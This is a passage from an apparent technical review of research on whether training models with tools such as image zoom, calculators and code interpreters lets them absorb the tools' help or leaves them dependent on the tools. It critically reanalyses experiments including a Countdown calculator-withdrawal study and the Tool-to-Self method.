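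Qwen2.5-VL could still have gained more from the tool. Two of the researchers reviewed its persistent failures by hand. They judged that it should have called the tool in 82 of 100 cases where it hadn't. In 52 of 99 cases where it did call the tool, it cropped the wrong region. A bonus of 0.1 for right answers that included a call didn't fix this. It made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, which increased both call gain and call harm.

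The study also found that tool-free accuracy depends on how the experimenter removes the tool. The starting Qwen3-VL scored 53.0% when the prompt left the tool out, but only 40.0% when the prompt described the tool and the software refused to run it. Its tool gap is therefore 8 points by the first method and 21 by the second. Fang and Sun tested AdaTIR by rejecting every call, so some of its 4.8-point lead may come from coping better with rejection.

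### The same training without the tool

Ma and colleagues then repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL ended at 64.4% tool-free accuracy, compared with 63.6% when trained with the tool. Qwen3-VL ended at 67.8%, compared with 68.1%. The two versions differed by just under 2 points at a typical checkpoint, so the final differences of 0.8 and 0.3 points are too small to show that either version was better.

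They ran this control to justify using the tool-free test to measure unaided ability, but it is more useful as a test of absorption. If the models trained with the crop-and-zoom tool had absorbed any appreciable part of what it does, they should have done better without it than the models that never had it. Both groups did about equally well, so on average training with the tool produced neither absorption nor dependence. The tool-free improvement of 15 or 16 points looks like learning from practice on the questions.

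Results are similar for agents released by other developers. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to edit images and do calculations. They tested each agent with its tools and again with a prompt that forbade code, and trained a text-only model on questions from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's. Without its tools, DeepEyesV2 lost to the text-only model on 11 of 15 vision and mathematics benchmarks, tied on two and won on two. These results give no sign that DeepEyesV2 had absorbed its tools. They might even suggest that it had become mildly dependent on them, but the comparison is loose, because a larger model had rewritten the text-only model's training examples and the ban on code put DeepEyesV2 in a situation it hadn't trained for.

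Access to the tools also made few additional questions solvable. At least one of the two tool-free alternatives solved 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. The overlap is partly this high because a question counts if either alternative gets it right.

Absorption also requires the model to use what the tool returns, and often it doesn't. Guo and colleagues replaced the results of DeepEyesV2's tool calls with an empty placeholder, and the correctness of its answers was unchanged on 90.0% of questions about real-world images. When they kept the results and deleted the calls, correctness was unchanged on 82.8%, about the same as when the model had no tools. The calls seemed to matter more to DeepEyesV2's correctness than the results did, although Thyme showed a slight difference in the other direction. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026),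 an audit of six models on five benchmarks, also found models that call tools without using the evidence they return, and traced most of the accuracy gains to a well-calibrated minority of cases.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) reports a small result in the other direction. Kim and colleagues started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-weight model that its developers had already trained to zoom into images, and gave it further reinforcement learning on 1,200 questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional scenes. The model used the zoom tool in about 20% of rollouts early on and about 2% by step 80, and its accuracy rose to 59.2%. An otherwise identical model that could not zoom during training or testing reached 58.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that early tool use helped the model learn and was then no longer needed.

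A difference of 1.1 points is weak evidence that the policy absorbed the zoom. Two training runs can differ by that much by chance. Mini-o3 was also already in the habit of zooming, so the ban may have hurt its performance early in training. And the policy trained with the tool could still zoom in the final test, though it rarely did. Even if the difference is real, it could have another cause. The best results in the study came from adding a term to the objective that rewarded more varied rollouts, while a reward for calling the tool added little. Early tool use may therefore have helped by leading the policy to try a wider range of approaches.

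### Counting what only the tool-trained model can solve

Models with equal average scores can still differ on individual questions. Training with a tool might teach a model to answer some questions unaided that it would otherwise have missed, but make it miss a similar number that it would otherwise have answered correctly. In *Tool-to-Self*, Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions directly.

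One experiment took a model that had learned to use visual tools by imitation and continued training it with reinforcement learning in two versions, one with tools and one without, using the same data and settings and four runs of each. The version with tools learned faster and peaked at a score of 0.76, against 0.72 for the other, but then declined while the version without tools kept improving. The tool gap peaked at 0.064 at step 125 and later shrank to 0.036. This could mean that the model was absorbing part of what the tools did, but ordinary learning would also shrink the gap if it left the tools with less to fix.

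To tell these apart, Cui and colleagues concentrated on "repairable" questions, which the original model got wrong by itself and right when it received the tool's output. They then measured the share of these that the tool-trained policy solved without tools but the policy trained without tools failed, which they call the internalization rate. Subtracting what ordinary training can do is sensible, and most claims of absorption are made without this step.

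The rate depended on what kind of help the tool had given. A vision model usually shrinks a large image before processing it, and a tool that works on the original can pick up details lost in the shrinking. To test for this, Cui and colleagues shrank the image exactly as the model does, enlarged it again, and ran the tool on the result. If the tool's output still led to the right answer, its help was computation-bound, meaning that the model's own input contained the evidence and the tool had only found or read it. Otherwise, its help was information-bound, meaning that the tool had supplied evidence missing from the model's input.

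The same tool can help in both ways. Suppose a model misreads a street sign that is legible in the shrunken image, and zooming in fixes the mistake. The help is computation-bound, because a model that was better at reading could have managed without the zoom. If shrinking the image turned the sign into a gray smudge, the help is information-bound, because no amount of training can recover the text from it.

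On computation-bound questions, the internalization rate rose to about 0.19 near step 163 and then fell to 0.14. On information-bound questions, it stayed around 0.02. The size of the decisive detail separated the two types, with the boundary at about one patch, the small square of pixels that the model processes as a unit. When Cui and colleagues gave the model higher-resolution versions of the images in the information-bound questions, the rate rose nearly to the level of the computation-bound questions, so the obstacle had been the lost detail.

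The 0.02 is a noise floor because neither policy has access to the evidence on information-bound questions. If one policy answers such a question correctly and the other doesn't, the likely reason is a lucky guess or a random difference between the two training runs. Absorption can't explain the difference, because the tool's output can't be worked out from the input. On this reasoning, the excess over 0.02 on the other questions, about 0.12 at the end of training, measures absorption.

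That probably overstates it. Two policies can disagree by chance only on questions that at least one of them can solve. Almost no information-bound questions meet that condition, but many more computation-bound questions do. Suppose two policies trained without tools each solve 40% of the repairable questions. If their successes were independent, the first would solve and the second would fail 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the questions, even with no absorption. Real policies with a common starting point overlap far more than that, but the chance rate could still be well above 2%. Comparing two of the four tool-free runs on the computation-bound questions would give a better floor. Raising the resolution doesn't settle the matter, because it lets both policies solve more questions and so also leaves more room for chance disagreement.

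The fall from 0.19 to 0.14 over training is ambiguous too. It could mean that the model lost some of what it had absorbed, as Cui and colleagues suggest, or that the version without tools was catching up. The version with tools learned faster, so for a while it would have been ahead on many questions even if it was learning nothing special from the tools. A training method that explicitly teaches the model to write the tools' outputs raised the rate to 0.42. This supports Cui and colleagues' reading because chance disagreement can't easily explain such a high rate, though that model was also better overall. Most likely, training with visual tools makes the model absorb some computation-bound help, in an amount that is smaller than 0.14 and hard to estimate.

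The equal averages in the crop-and-zoom study are also compatible with a small amount of absorption. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's questions are repairable and computation-bound. If the full 0.14 were absorption, with no losses elsewhere, tool-free accuracy would rise by 1.4 points, too little for Ma and colleagues to have detected reliably. Their benchmarks also emphasize tiny details in very large images, where much of a zoom's help is probably information-bound.

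### Beyond images

The distinction also applies to other tools. A calculator's help is computation-bound, since an expression such as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46) already contains everything that determines its value. A search engine's help is information-bound when the prompt asks about last night's election and doesn't give the result. Search differs from zooming because many questions can depend on the same fact, so a model can store the fact in its weights and reuse it. The missing pixels of a new image don't help with other questions, and the model has had no chance to learn them.

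Few studies of text and code compare matched models, one trained with a tool and one without, when neither can use the tool. Most, like ReTool, test each model only under the conditions in which it trained. Xu and Wang tested this way on Countdown, where reinforcement learning reached 50.6% without a calculator and 56.6% with one. So did Xu, Chen and Li (2026) in *CLEANER*, where a 7-billion-weight model scored 15.4% on AIME 2024 after training without a code interpreter and 40.2% after training with one. The 40.2% doesn't show whether the model absorbed any of what the interpreter does, because the model could use the interpreter during the test.

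In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this question. They trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights to reason with a Python interpreter, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and report scores with and without the interpreter, both before and after training. The figures below are for BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems.

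| Model | Stage | Tool-available accuracy (%) | Tool-free accuracy (%) | Tool gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion | before | 50.3 | 54.3 | −4.0 |
| 4 billion | after | 71.3 | 58.5 | +12.8 |
| 30 billion | before | 58.0 | 66.0 | −8.0 |
| 30 billion | after | 82.5 | 71.0 | +11.5 |

By the drift formula, 16.8 of the smaller model's 21.0 points of improvement are tool-induced, as are 19.5 of the larger model's 24.5, or 80% for both. This is nearly the reverse of the crop-and-zoom result. Some of the tool-induced improvement again comes from removing harm the tool did before training. The models almost never called the interpreter then, so merely being offered it must have lowered their scores by 4 or 8 points. But if both models had started with equal scores with and without the tool, it would still account for 70% to 75% of the improvement.

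So the finding that most of the gain appears without the tool does not carry over to code, at least in this case. One reason may be how these models use the interpreter. Cheng and colleagues sorted the larger model's solved problems by the purpose of the code and found that exploring small cases and searching through possibilities were more common than plain calculation. Such help is computation-bound, because the problem statement determines the result, but checking a hundred thousand combinations in writing would take far more text than a model has room for. A model can absorb a tool's help only if the input contains the necessary information and the computation is short enough for the model to carry out.

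Averaged over five sets of contest problems, tool-free accuracy rose from 58.2% to 61.7% for the smaller model and from 67.1% to 72.8% for the larger one. On AIME 2025, however, the smaller model's tool-free accuracy fell from 82.5% to 79.2%. The average gains can't count as absorption without a comparison to a matching model trained only on text. Cheng and colleagues also mixed text-only rollouts into the imitation data to protect tool-free reasoning, so their models practiced it directly.

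The evidence on search is more limited. *AdaSearch* (2025) compares Search-R1, the search-trained model of Jin and colleagues, with the same base model after reinforcement learning without search. Search-R1 was more accurate, but it searched on every question, so its score is weak evidence of what it could have answered without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents with all tools removed. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions meant to require long web searches, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without tools. But these are finished models, which may have acquired the knowledge behind their scores at any stage of training.

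*MMSearch-R1* (2025) reports that the share of questions a model answered correctly without searching clearly rose during training with search. The model could search during that test, so the share depends on how often it chose to. A model that searches less will answer more questions correctly without searching, even if it has learned no new facts.

Reinforcement learning without a search engine can also improve a model's recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families to answer factual questions from memory and measured an average relative gain of about 27%. They attribute the gain mainly to facts the models already held but rarely produced, which became their default answers after training. A search-trained model that gets better at answering from memory may have improved in the same way, without storing anything from the documents it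 retrieved.

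## When does training with a tool leave a model unable to work without it?

The clearest case of dependence is a small model that learned to call a calculator constantly and then never had to work without one during training. Two students in a Stanford course on reinforcement learning trained a model with half a billion weights to play Countdown. During reinforcement learning, one policy never had a calculator, another always had it, and a third lost it gradually. When the students tested all three without a calculator, the policy that never had one and the policy that gradually lost it each got 36.8% of attempts right. The policy that always had it got 3.6%, about 33 points lower.

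### Taking the calculator away during training

At first the model almost never used the calculator, even when the prompt contained two worked examples. The students therefore added an imitation stage. They had a 7-billion-parameter model solve Countdown problems, kept 5,000 correct rollouts that each contained at least one calculator call, and trained the small model on 4,900 of them. They then ran reinforcement learning for 100 updates, with eight rollouts per problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

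For the third policy, the calculator was available in each rollout with probability

$$p(t) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{\tfrac{2}{3}T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the current update and $T$ is the total number. With 100 updates, about half the rollouts had a calculator at update 33 and none had one after update 67. In a rollout without it, the software treated any call as ordinary text and returned nothing, so the policy earned a reward only for what it could work out itself.

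The students also ran all three conditions from a smaller imitation set of 865 rollouts that the small model had produced itself. They trained a final policy without the extra imitation stage and without a calculator. For each policy, the table gives pass@1, the share of single attempts that are right, and pass@8, the share of problems for which at least one of eight attempts is right.

| Imitation set | Calculator during RL | Tool-free pass@1 (%) | Tool-free pass@8 (%) | Tool-available pass@1 (%) | Tool-available pass@8 (%) |
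|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,900 examples | never | 36.8 | 60.2 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
| 4,900 examples | always | 3.6 | 21.2 | 54.3 | 72.1 |
| 4,900 examples | withdrawn | 36.8 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 64.3 |
| 865 examples | never | 55.1 | 72.3 | 57.6 | 70.1 |
| 865 examples | always | 57.9 | 71.8 | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| 865 examples | withdrawn | 56.0 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 72.1 |
| none | never | 55.3 | 72.9 | 58.8 | 72.4 |

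Each row is a single training run, tested on 50 problems with 16 attempts at each. Most of these scores have 95% intervals of about 9 to 13 points either way, which account for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs. When Xu and Wang tested five Countdown policies on both 50 and 1,024 problems, the pass@1 scores differed by 2.5 to 6.4 points between the two tests. A fall of 33 points is too large for the choice of problems to explain. The benefit of always having the calculator is much less certain, because 54.3% is only 6 points above the score of the policy that had no calculator between imitation and the test.

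Gradually withdrawing the calculator prevented the collapse. The students also conclude that the policy absorbed arithmetic while keeping most of the gain from the tool, but the scores don't support this. On pass@1, the policy tied with the one that never had a calculator in reinforcement learning when working without the tool, and led by 0.4 points when using it. The small leads on pass@8 are well within the noise. Judging by these scores, the two policies ended up much alike.

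Their main evidence for absorption is that the average reward kept rising, from 0.420 to 0.485, after the calculator was removed. This shows the policy was still learning, but a policy that never had a calculator also improves with practice. The rollout they print as an example of internalized arithmetic isn't very convincing either. The policy multiplies 44 by 19 and gets 876 (the correct answer is 836), then solves the problem by adding three numbers.

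The policy in the last row of the table, which skipped the extra imitation stage, beat all three policies trained on the large imitation set by at least 18 points on pass@1 when none had a calculator. It had already learned Countdown from an earlier round of imitation, and the students think that copying the larger model overwrote some of that skill. Withdrawing the calculator did not restore it.

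### Lost skill or a bad habit?

The students describe the collapse as behavioral, meaning that the policy could still solve the problems but kept calling a calculator that wasn't available. About two thirds of its 800 test rollouts contained at least one call, while none of the rollouts from the other two policies did. In one rollout, with the numbers 49, 41 and 73 and the target 17, the policy calls the calculator on 73 − 49 − 41 and gets no reply. It then writes 17 between calculator tags about 130 times, until it reaches the length limit, and never gives an answer.

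The policy would have failed here even if it had stopped and answered, because 73 − 49 − 41 is −17 and it needed 49 + 41 − 73. The students mistakenly conclude that it had found the right value and merely failed to submit it.

Futile calls seem to be only part of the problem. Even if every success came from the 34% of rollouts that contained no call, those rollouts would have been right only about 11% of the time (3.6 divided by 34), far below the 36.8% of the policy that never had a calculator. The policy may have lost some of its skill at Countdown, or the unfamiliar test prompt may have hurt its performance. That prompt left out the explanation of the calculator, which this policy had seen in every prompt during reinforcement learning.

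A few simple tests could distinguish between these possibilities. The students could have blocked the tag that opens a call, forcing the model to continue in text. They could have asked it for the values of expressions it used to send to the calculator. Or they could have continued training for a few updates without the calculator, since a very fast recovery would suggest that the skill was still there. The project includes none of these tests, so it shows that the model depends on the calculator but not why.

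### Calling a tool too often

The students write that earlier work had predicted the collapse, citing *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026). That study is mostly about a different problem, overuse, which means calling a tool when the model could have found the answer without it or when the call adds nothing.

Zeng and colleagues trained models of 3, 7 and 32 billion weights with the ReTool recipe and an outcome-only reward. On problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, the 7-billion-weight model's turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The smallest model's tool calls rose especially fast. The researchers estimated a reasonable upper limit on calls from the correct answers among 1,024 attempts per problem by each model after imitation training. After reinforcement learning, the models exceeded this limit. This suggests that they called the tool too often, but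 the limit may be too low, because they also solved problems that the earlier models couldn't, and those problems may need more calls.

Questions that models can already solve without tools are better evidence. For each of 16 models, Zeng and colleagues took the GSM8K word problems that the model got right in at least half of eight attempts without tools, and offered it a Python interpreter. Accuracy on these solvable problems fell for 14 of the 16 models. The table shows the six models they class as frontier as of April 2026. The last two columns combine the solvable problems with the rest, weighted by the number of each.

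| Model | Calls per solvable problem | Solvable, tool-free (%) | Solvable, tool-available (%) | All problems, tool-free (%) | All problems, tool-available (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 98.0 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 | 99.3 | 94.2 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
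| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 96.4 | 79.7 | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 95.2 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 87.2 |

The losses on solvable problems are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues chose those problems using the same tool-free attempts that they report. Some of those successes were lucky, so the score would probably have fallen on a second try even without tools. The figures for all problems don't have this flaw, and five of the six models still lose between 2 and 10 points. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, gains a lot from tools, but that gain means little. Without tools it got only 36.4% of grade-school problems right, while an open model with 7 billion weights got 91.6%, so a fault in the format or grading of its answers seems more likely than an inability to do the problems.

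The calls may not have caused all of the harm. GPT-5.2 made one call for every ten solvable problems and lost 4.3 points. If the calls caused the whole loss, more than 40% of them must have led to a wrong answer on a problem the model would otherwise have got right. The description of the tool in the prompt may have caused some of the loss, as it did for the image models that Ma and colleagues tested.

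Zeng and colleagues also measured how closely a model's tool calls track what it knows. They ran 1,024 tool-free attempts at each problem, grouped the problems by success rate, and counted the tool calls in each group. Calls did not consistently fall as the success rate rose. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, made 2.2 calls per problem even on those it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. On problems it solved less than 20% of the time without tools, it often made no calls.

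They conclude that models misjudge the limits of their own knowledge. The missing calls on hard problems support this well. The extra calls on easy problems are weaker evidence, because a model that can answer correctly without the tool might still check its answer if calls carry no penalty. Zeng and colleagues make the same point in their theoretical section, where any gain in accuracy justifies a call without a penalty. But on the easiest problems the calls often lowered accuracy, and a model that judged its limits accurately wouldn't make those calls even without a penalty.

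They tried a remedy for each cause. To correct the misjudgment, they trained models on pairs of answers to the same question, making the answer with few tool calls more likely relative to the one with many. This cut calls by 82.8% and raised accuracy by about 3 points for the 32-billion-weight ReTool model, compared with 22.7% and about 1 point for Qwen3-8B.

The other remedy, from Zeng and colleagues, changed the reward. They sampled 32 rollouts per question and deducted 0.05 per tool call from right answers, except those with the fewest calls, which kept the full reward. Averaged over three benchmarks, calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Accuracy fell by about a point for the smaller model and rose by about a point for the larger. Both remedies reduce overuse, but the models still had tools in these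 tests, so the results don't show whether either remedy reduces dependence.

### Overuse and dependence can come apart

A model can overuse a tool without depending on it, because dependence means performing poorly once the tool is removed. For example, in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), a model trained with a zoom tool kept calling it frequently, but its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on a test of small visual details.

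Dependence on a tool can also hide overuse. A call is unnecessary only if the model could have done the task without it at that moment. If training with a calculator makes a model worse at arithmetic, calls that used to be unnecessary become necessary, and measured overuse falls, which looks like an improvement. A low count of unnecessary calls therefore doesn't show that the model can work without the tool.

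A broken tool differs from a missing one because the model still gets a reply of some kind. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, tested the effect of broken tools on models of 3 and 7 billion weights that they had trained with Python and a search engine. Their method estimates the chance of a right final answer before and after each tool call, and credits the call with the difference. For example, if a search raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the text of the search request gets a credit of 0.3.

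Kumar and colleagues took 200 questions that the starting model could answer unaided, forced the trained model to call a search tool, and replaced the result. The larger model got 85.5% right with working search, 83.0% with an empty result and 78.0% with garbled text, so it mostly recovered from bad results. They attribute this to their method of assigning credit, but they didn't run the same test on a model trained in the ordinary way, which might have recovered just as well.

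They also tested the models without any tools. The larger model's tool-free accuracy on GSM8K was 91.6% before training and 91.4% after it, and the smaller model's was 85.3% and 85.6%. They conclude that their training does not create dependence on tools. However, this benchmark is a weak test of dependence because the tools hardly helped on it. The larger model scored 91.2% with tools, no better than without them.

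### Why did the Countdown policy collapse when others didn't?

Ma and colleagues' image models ended up performing as well as matching models trained without the tool, and Kumar and colleagues' models had no measurable loss in performance. The Countdown policy lost nearly all of its performance. It was much smaller than the other models, had a much stronger tendency to call its tool, and got more help from it than Kumar and colleagues' models got from theirs on GSM8K. If it called the tool in every rollout, it also had no practice working without it. Any of these differences could matter, and the studies mostly change several at once.

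The students emphasize model size as the explanation. A smaller model has less skill of its own, so it gains more by relying on the calculator. But small size alone is not enough to cause the collapse, because the same half-billion-weight model did not collapse after training on the smaller imitation set, even with a permanent calculator.

There is slight evidence that, among larger models, size affects how much a model comes to depend on its tools. Zeng and colleagues' figures for GSM8K imply that the 7-billion-weight ReTool model scored 85.8% without tools, down from 91.6% for its starting model, while the 32-billion-weight ReTool model scored 94.9%, down from 95.4%. On 60 AIME problems, also without tools, the smaller ReTool model solved only one problem in at least half of its attempts, while its starting model solved nine that often. The larger ReTool model solved ten that often, and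 its starting model eleven. The smaller model seems to have become dependent on its tools, and the larger one little or not at all.

I would not lean on it heavily, however.

The ReTool models were trained by imitation as well as reinforcement learning, so either stage could have caused the damage. The study also gives the starting 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K accuracy with tools as 60.7% in one place, but its figures elsewhere imply 87.5%. Neither the Countdown project nor Zeng and colleagues' study compares models trained with and without a tool at several sizes.

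The effect of the habit learned by imitation has been tested better, because the Countdown project ran the same reinforcement learning after two different imitation sets. Policies with access to the calculator averaged five or six calls per rollout after the large set, and never more than 0.22 after the small one. Only the large set led to a collapse. The number of examples and the style of the larger model are more likely reasons for the difference than the one the students give. They think the small set taught a weaker habit because the model that produced it called the calculator in only about 1.5% of its rollouts, but they had discarded every rollout without a call, so every example in both sets contained one.

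Imitation seems to produce rigid habits in other settings too. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained one 7-billion-weight agent by imitation and another by reinforcement learning, then changed the tools' names and descriptions. The imitation-trained agent relied more on memorized names, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning was better at working from the descriptions. Neither test removed the tools, so the results support the explanation only indirectly.

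Hu and colleagues derived that calling spreads when rollouts with a call succeed more often, so a model should be more likely to become dependent on a tool that gives it a larger advantage. The Countdown scores are consistent with this. Among policies that never had a calculator in reinforcement learning, access to one at test time added 11.6 points after training on the large imitation set and 2.5 after training on the small one. But the habit of calling also differed between these two cases, so the project can't separate its effect from that of the advantage. A large advantage doesn't always lead to dependence, since Cheng and colleagues' models came to gain a great deal from a Python interpreter and still improved without it. A direct test would vary only the advantage, for example by making the calculator return wrong values in a fixed share of calls.

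The remaining explanation is practice without the tool, which the withdrawal schedule tested most directly. The policy that always had the calculator and the one that had it withdrawn shared the same starting point, large imitation set and number of updates. The policy that had to finish some rollouts without the calculator did not collapse. The experiment is small, with one run of each, but the difference is very large.

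Tool-free practice could also account for much of what the other explanations seem to explain. A policy with a weak calling habit usually works without the calculator even when it is always available, so it still gets this practice. Kumar and colleagues' models were free to answer without a call, and Cheng and colleagues included text-only rollouts in their imitation data. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) offers further evidence from DeepEyesV2, the image agent that learned its tool habits by imitation. The paper reports that the agent's tool-free reasoning stayed underdeveloped during reinforcement learning, and that balancing rollouts with and without tools during training kept the agent from settling into using tools almost all the time.

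If this is right, the models most at risk are those that call a tool in nearly every training rollout, whatever their size. Search-R1, which searched on every question in the *AdaSearch* comparison, would be a good model to test without its search engine.

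## How can a tool be absorbed on purpose?

The most direct way to make a model absorb a tool is to train it to write what the tool would have returned. Ordinary reinforcement learning with tools doesn't do this, because the loss mask excludes the tool's output from the update. Cui and colleagues found that such training with visual tools produces only a little absorption, and they designed a method called Tool-to-Self to produce more.

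The method uses three specialist vision programs. One reads text in an image, one converts a chart into a table, and one finds a named object and crops the image around it. During training, the model gradually takes over writing their outputs, and by the end it works without the programs.

### One chart question through Tool-to-Self

Suppose a bar chart shows a country's exports as 34 in 2021, 41 in 2022 and 52 in 2023, and the question asks how much they rose from 2021 to 2023. The starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion weights, misreads the last bar as 47 and answers 13. The researchers then run the chart tool and give the model the resulting table. If the model now correctly answers 18, they count the question as repairable and keep it.

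They then check that the model's input contains enough detail to read the chart. As in their earlier diagnostic test, they run the tool on the image at the resolution the model works with. If the resulting table no longer determines the answer, they raise the resolution until it does, and they discard the question if no feasible resolution is enough. The tool outputs that the model learns to write come from this same version of the image, so the model is never trained to produce a detail that its input lacks. The method and its results therefore apply only to computation-bound help, not to tools that bring in new information, such as a search engine.

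Next comes imitation. A much larger model arranges each repaired attempt into a complete rollout, with reasoning, a tool call, the tool's real output and the answer. The small model trains on about 10,000 examples with the loss

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = L_{\text{rollout}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{output}}$$

The first term covers the reasoning, the call and the answer, and the second covers the tool's output. In the chart example, the second term trains the model to write "2023: 52" from the image.

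Reinforcement learning then runs for 600 updates. At the start, the software executes every call. The probability of execution falls in a straight line to zero at update 500, so at update 250 it is one half. When the software withholds a call, the policy has to write the table itself and continue from whatever it wrote. The chart tool still runs, but its table goes to the training program and stays out of the policy's context. The reward is

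$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\, R_{\text{output}}$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures whether the final answer is right and $R_{\text{output}}$ is the average similarity, over the withheld calls, between what the policy wrote and what the tool returned. Each tool has its own measure of similarity. Suppose the measure for charts is the share of values that are right. A rollout that writes 34, 41 and 50 and answers 16 earns 0 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.33, while one that writes the correct table and answers 18 earns 1.5. Under an outcome-only reward, the first rollout would earn no more than one that misread every bar.

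This reward also encourages the policy to keep making calls. If no call is withheld, $R_{\text{output}}$ is zero, so a right answer without a call scores 1, while a right answer with a faithfully imitated output scores up to 1.5. The policy kept requesting tools after they had stopped running. Cui and colleagues suggest that a request helps the model specify what to look for, which may also be true.

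The last ingredient is distillation, which here means training the unaided model to match its own predictions when it has the real tool output. The distillation loss is

$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{m}{|W|} \sum_{t \in W} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t, o)\,\Big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $h_t$ is the text the policy has written so far, $o$ is the real tool output, and $W$ is the set of positions in the parts of the rollout that the policy simulated. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. The factor $m$ is 1 if the model reaches the right answer when it has the real output, and 0 otherwise.

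In the chart example, suppose the policy has just written "2023:". With the real table in context, it gives 52 a probability of 0.95. Without the table, it gives 52 a probability of 0.3 and 50 a probability of 0.6. Training holds the first predictions fixed and moves the second toward them, which shifts probability from 50 to 52. The total loss is the ordinary GRPO loss plus 0.05 times $L_{\text{distill}}$. The reward is one number for a whole rollout, whereas the distillation loss can correct a single wrong digit.

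### How well it worked

The fairest comparison is with reinforcement learning without tools, run from the same fine-tuned model with the same settings. Tool-to-Self scored higher on all 13 benchmarks, which cover documents, charts, small visual details, mathematics, science diagrams and general questions about images. The averages below leave out two of the 13. The internalization rate, defined as before, covers only computation-bound questions. Output similarity is $R_{\text{output}}$ over the last 100 updates.

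| Training | Average score | Internalization rate | Output similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 70.8 | – | – |
| Tool-to-Self | 74.3 | 0.42 | 0.783 |
| No output prediction during imitation | 71.5 | 0.18 | 0.486 |
| No reward for output similarity | 73.0 | 0.30 | 0.618 |
| No distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 | 0.721 |
| Neither of those two signals | 72.1 | 0.16 | 0.552 |
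| Sudden withdrawal at update 250 | 72.5 | 0.27 | 0.665 |
| Call price in place of withdrawal | 71.9 | 0.13 | – |

Learning to predict outputs during imitation mattered most. Without it, the model's lead over training without tools shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7.

Gradually withdrawing the tool did little by itself. When Cui and colleagues removed both the similarity reward and the distillation loss, the internalization rate was 0.16, close to the 0.14 after ordinary training with tools. This is consistent with the Countdown project, where withdrawing the calculator prevented a collapse but produced no clear sign of absorption. Penalizing each tool call did no better, with a rate of 0.13, as the idealized dynamics would suggest.

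Distillation, a simpler method, achieved 2.2 points of the 3.5-point gain, reaching an average of 73.0 with the same 30,000 examples, vision tools and training budget.

Tool-to-Self's largest lead over reinforcement learning without tools was 11.9 points on V*, a test of small details in large images. This is surprising, since much of a tool's help on such images should be information-bound. Reinforcement learning without tools lowered the V* score from 78.5 to 73.3, which explains part of the lead. Tool-to-Self reached 85.2, a gain of 6.7 points over the starting model.

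The paper also compares the tool-free model with five published 7-billion-weight models that use tools when they answer. The tool-free model beat the best of them on eight benchmarks (by less than a point on four of these), tied on one and lost on four. Its biggest loss was on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, where it scored 81.2 and the best tool-using model scored 88.2. These models had different training data, so the comparison is better evidence of whether a tool-free model can compete than of the method's value.

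Answering without the tools was 3.6 times as fast as answering with them. The model saves time because it doesn't run the specialist programs or process the images they return, though it still spends time writing its own version of their output. The speedup should depend heavily on the tools and hardware.

If the training only made the model more consistent at what it could already do, without adding new ability, the starting model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Cui and colleagues compared the two models' pass@k for up to 256 attempts on document reading, mathematics and general image questions. The trained model stayed ahead on all three, and its lead grew on mathematics.

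That is good evidence of new ability, but the ability may not have come from the vision tools. The baseline was the original Qwen model, which had gone through neither the imitation stage nor reinforcement learning, so some of the gain could have come from the larger model that prepared the imitation examples. Giving the model trained without tools 256 attempts would have tested this.

### Rewriting tool outputs as reasoning

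A second method trains a model to absorb its tools entirely by imitation, after reinforcement learning has finished. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models four tools that locate objects, trace their outlines, estimate distances and work out the direction of an object or camera. They first trained the models to use the tools, then collected about 42,000 successful rollouts. A larger model rewrote each rollout as a continuous explanation that presents the tools' findings as ordinary observations about the image. For example, if a tool returned a distance of 2.41 meters for a mug, the explanation says that the mug is 2.41 meters away.

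The model then trained on both the tool-free explanation and the original tool-using version of every rollout. The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter model on 516 multiple-choice questions that combine several of these skills.

| Stage | Tool-free accuracy (%) | Tool-available accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
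| After training on both versions | 72.7 | 91.3 |

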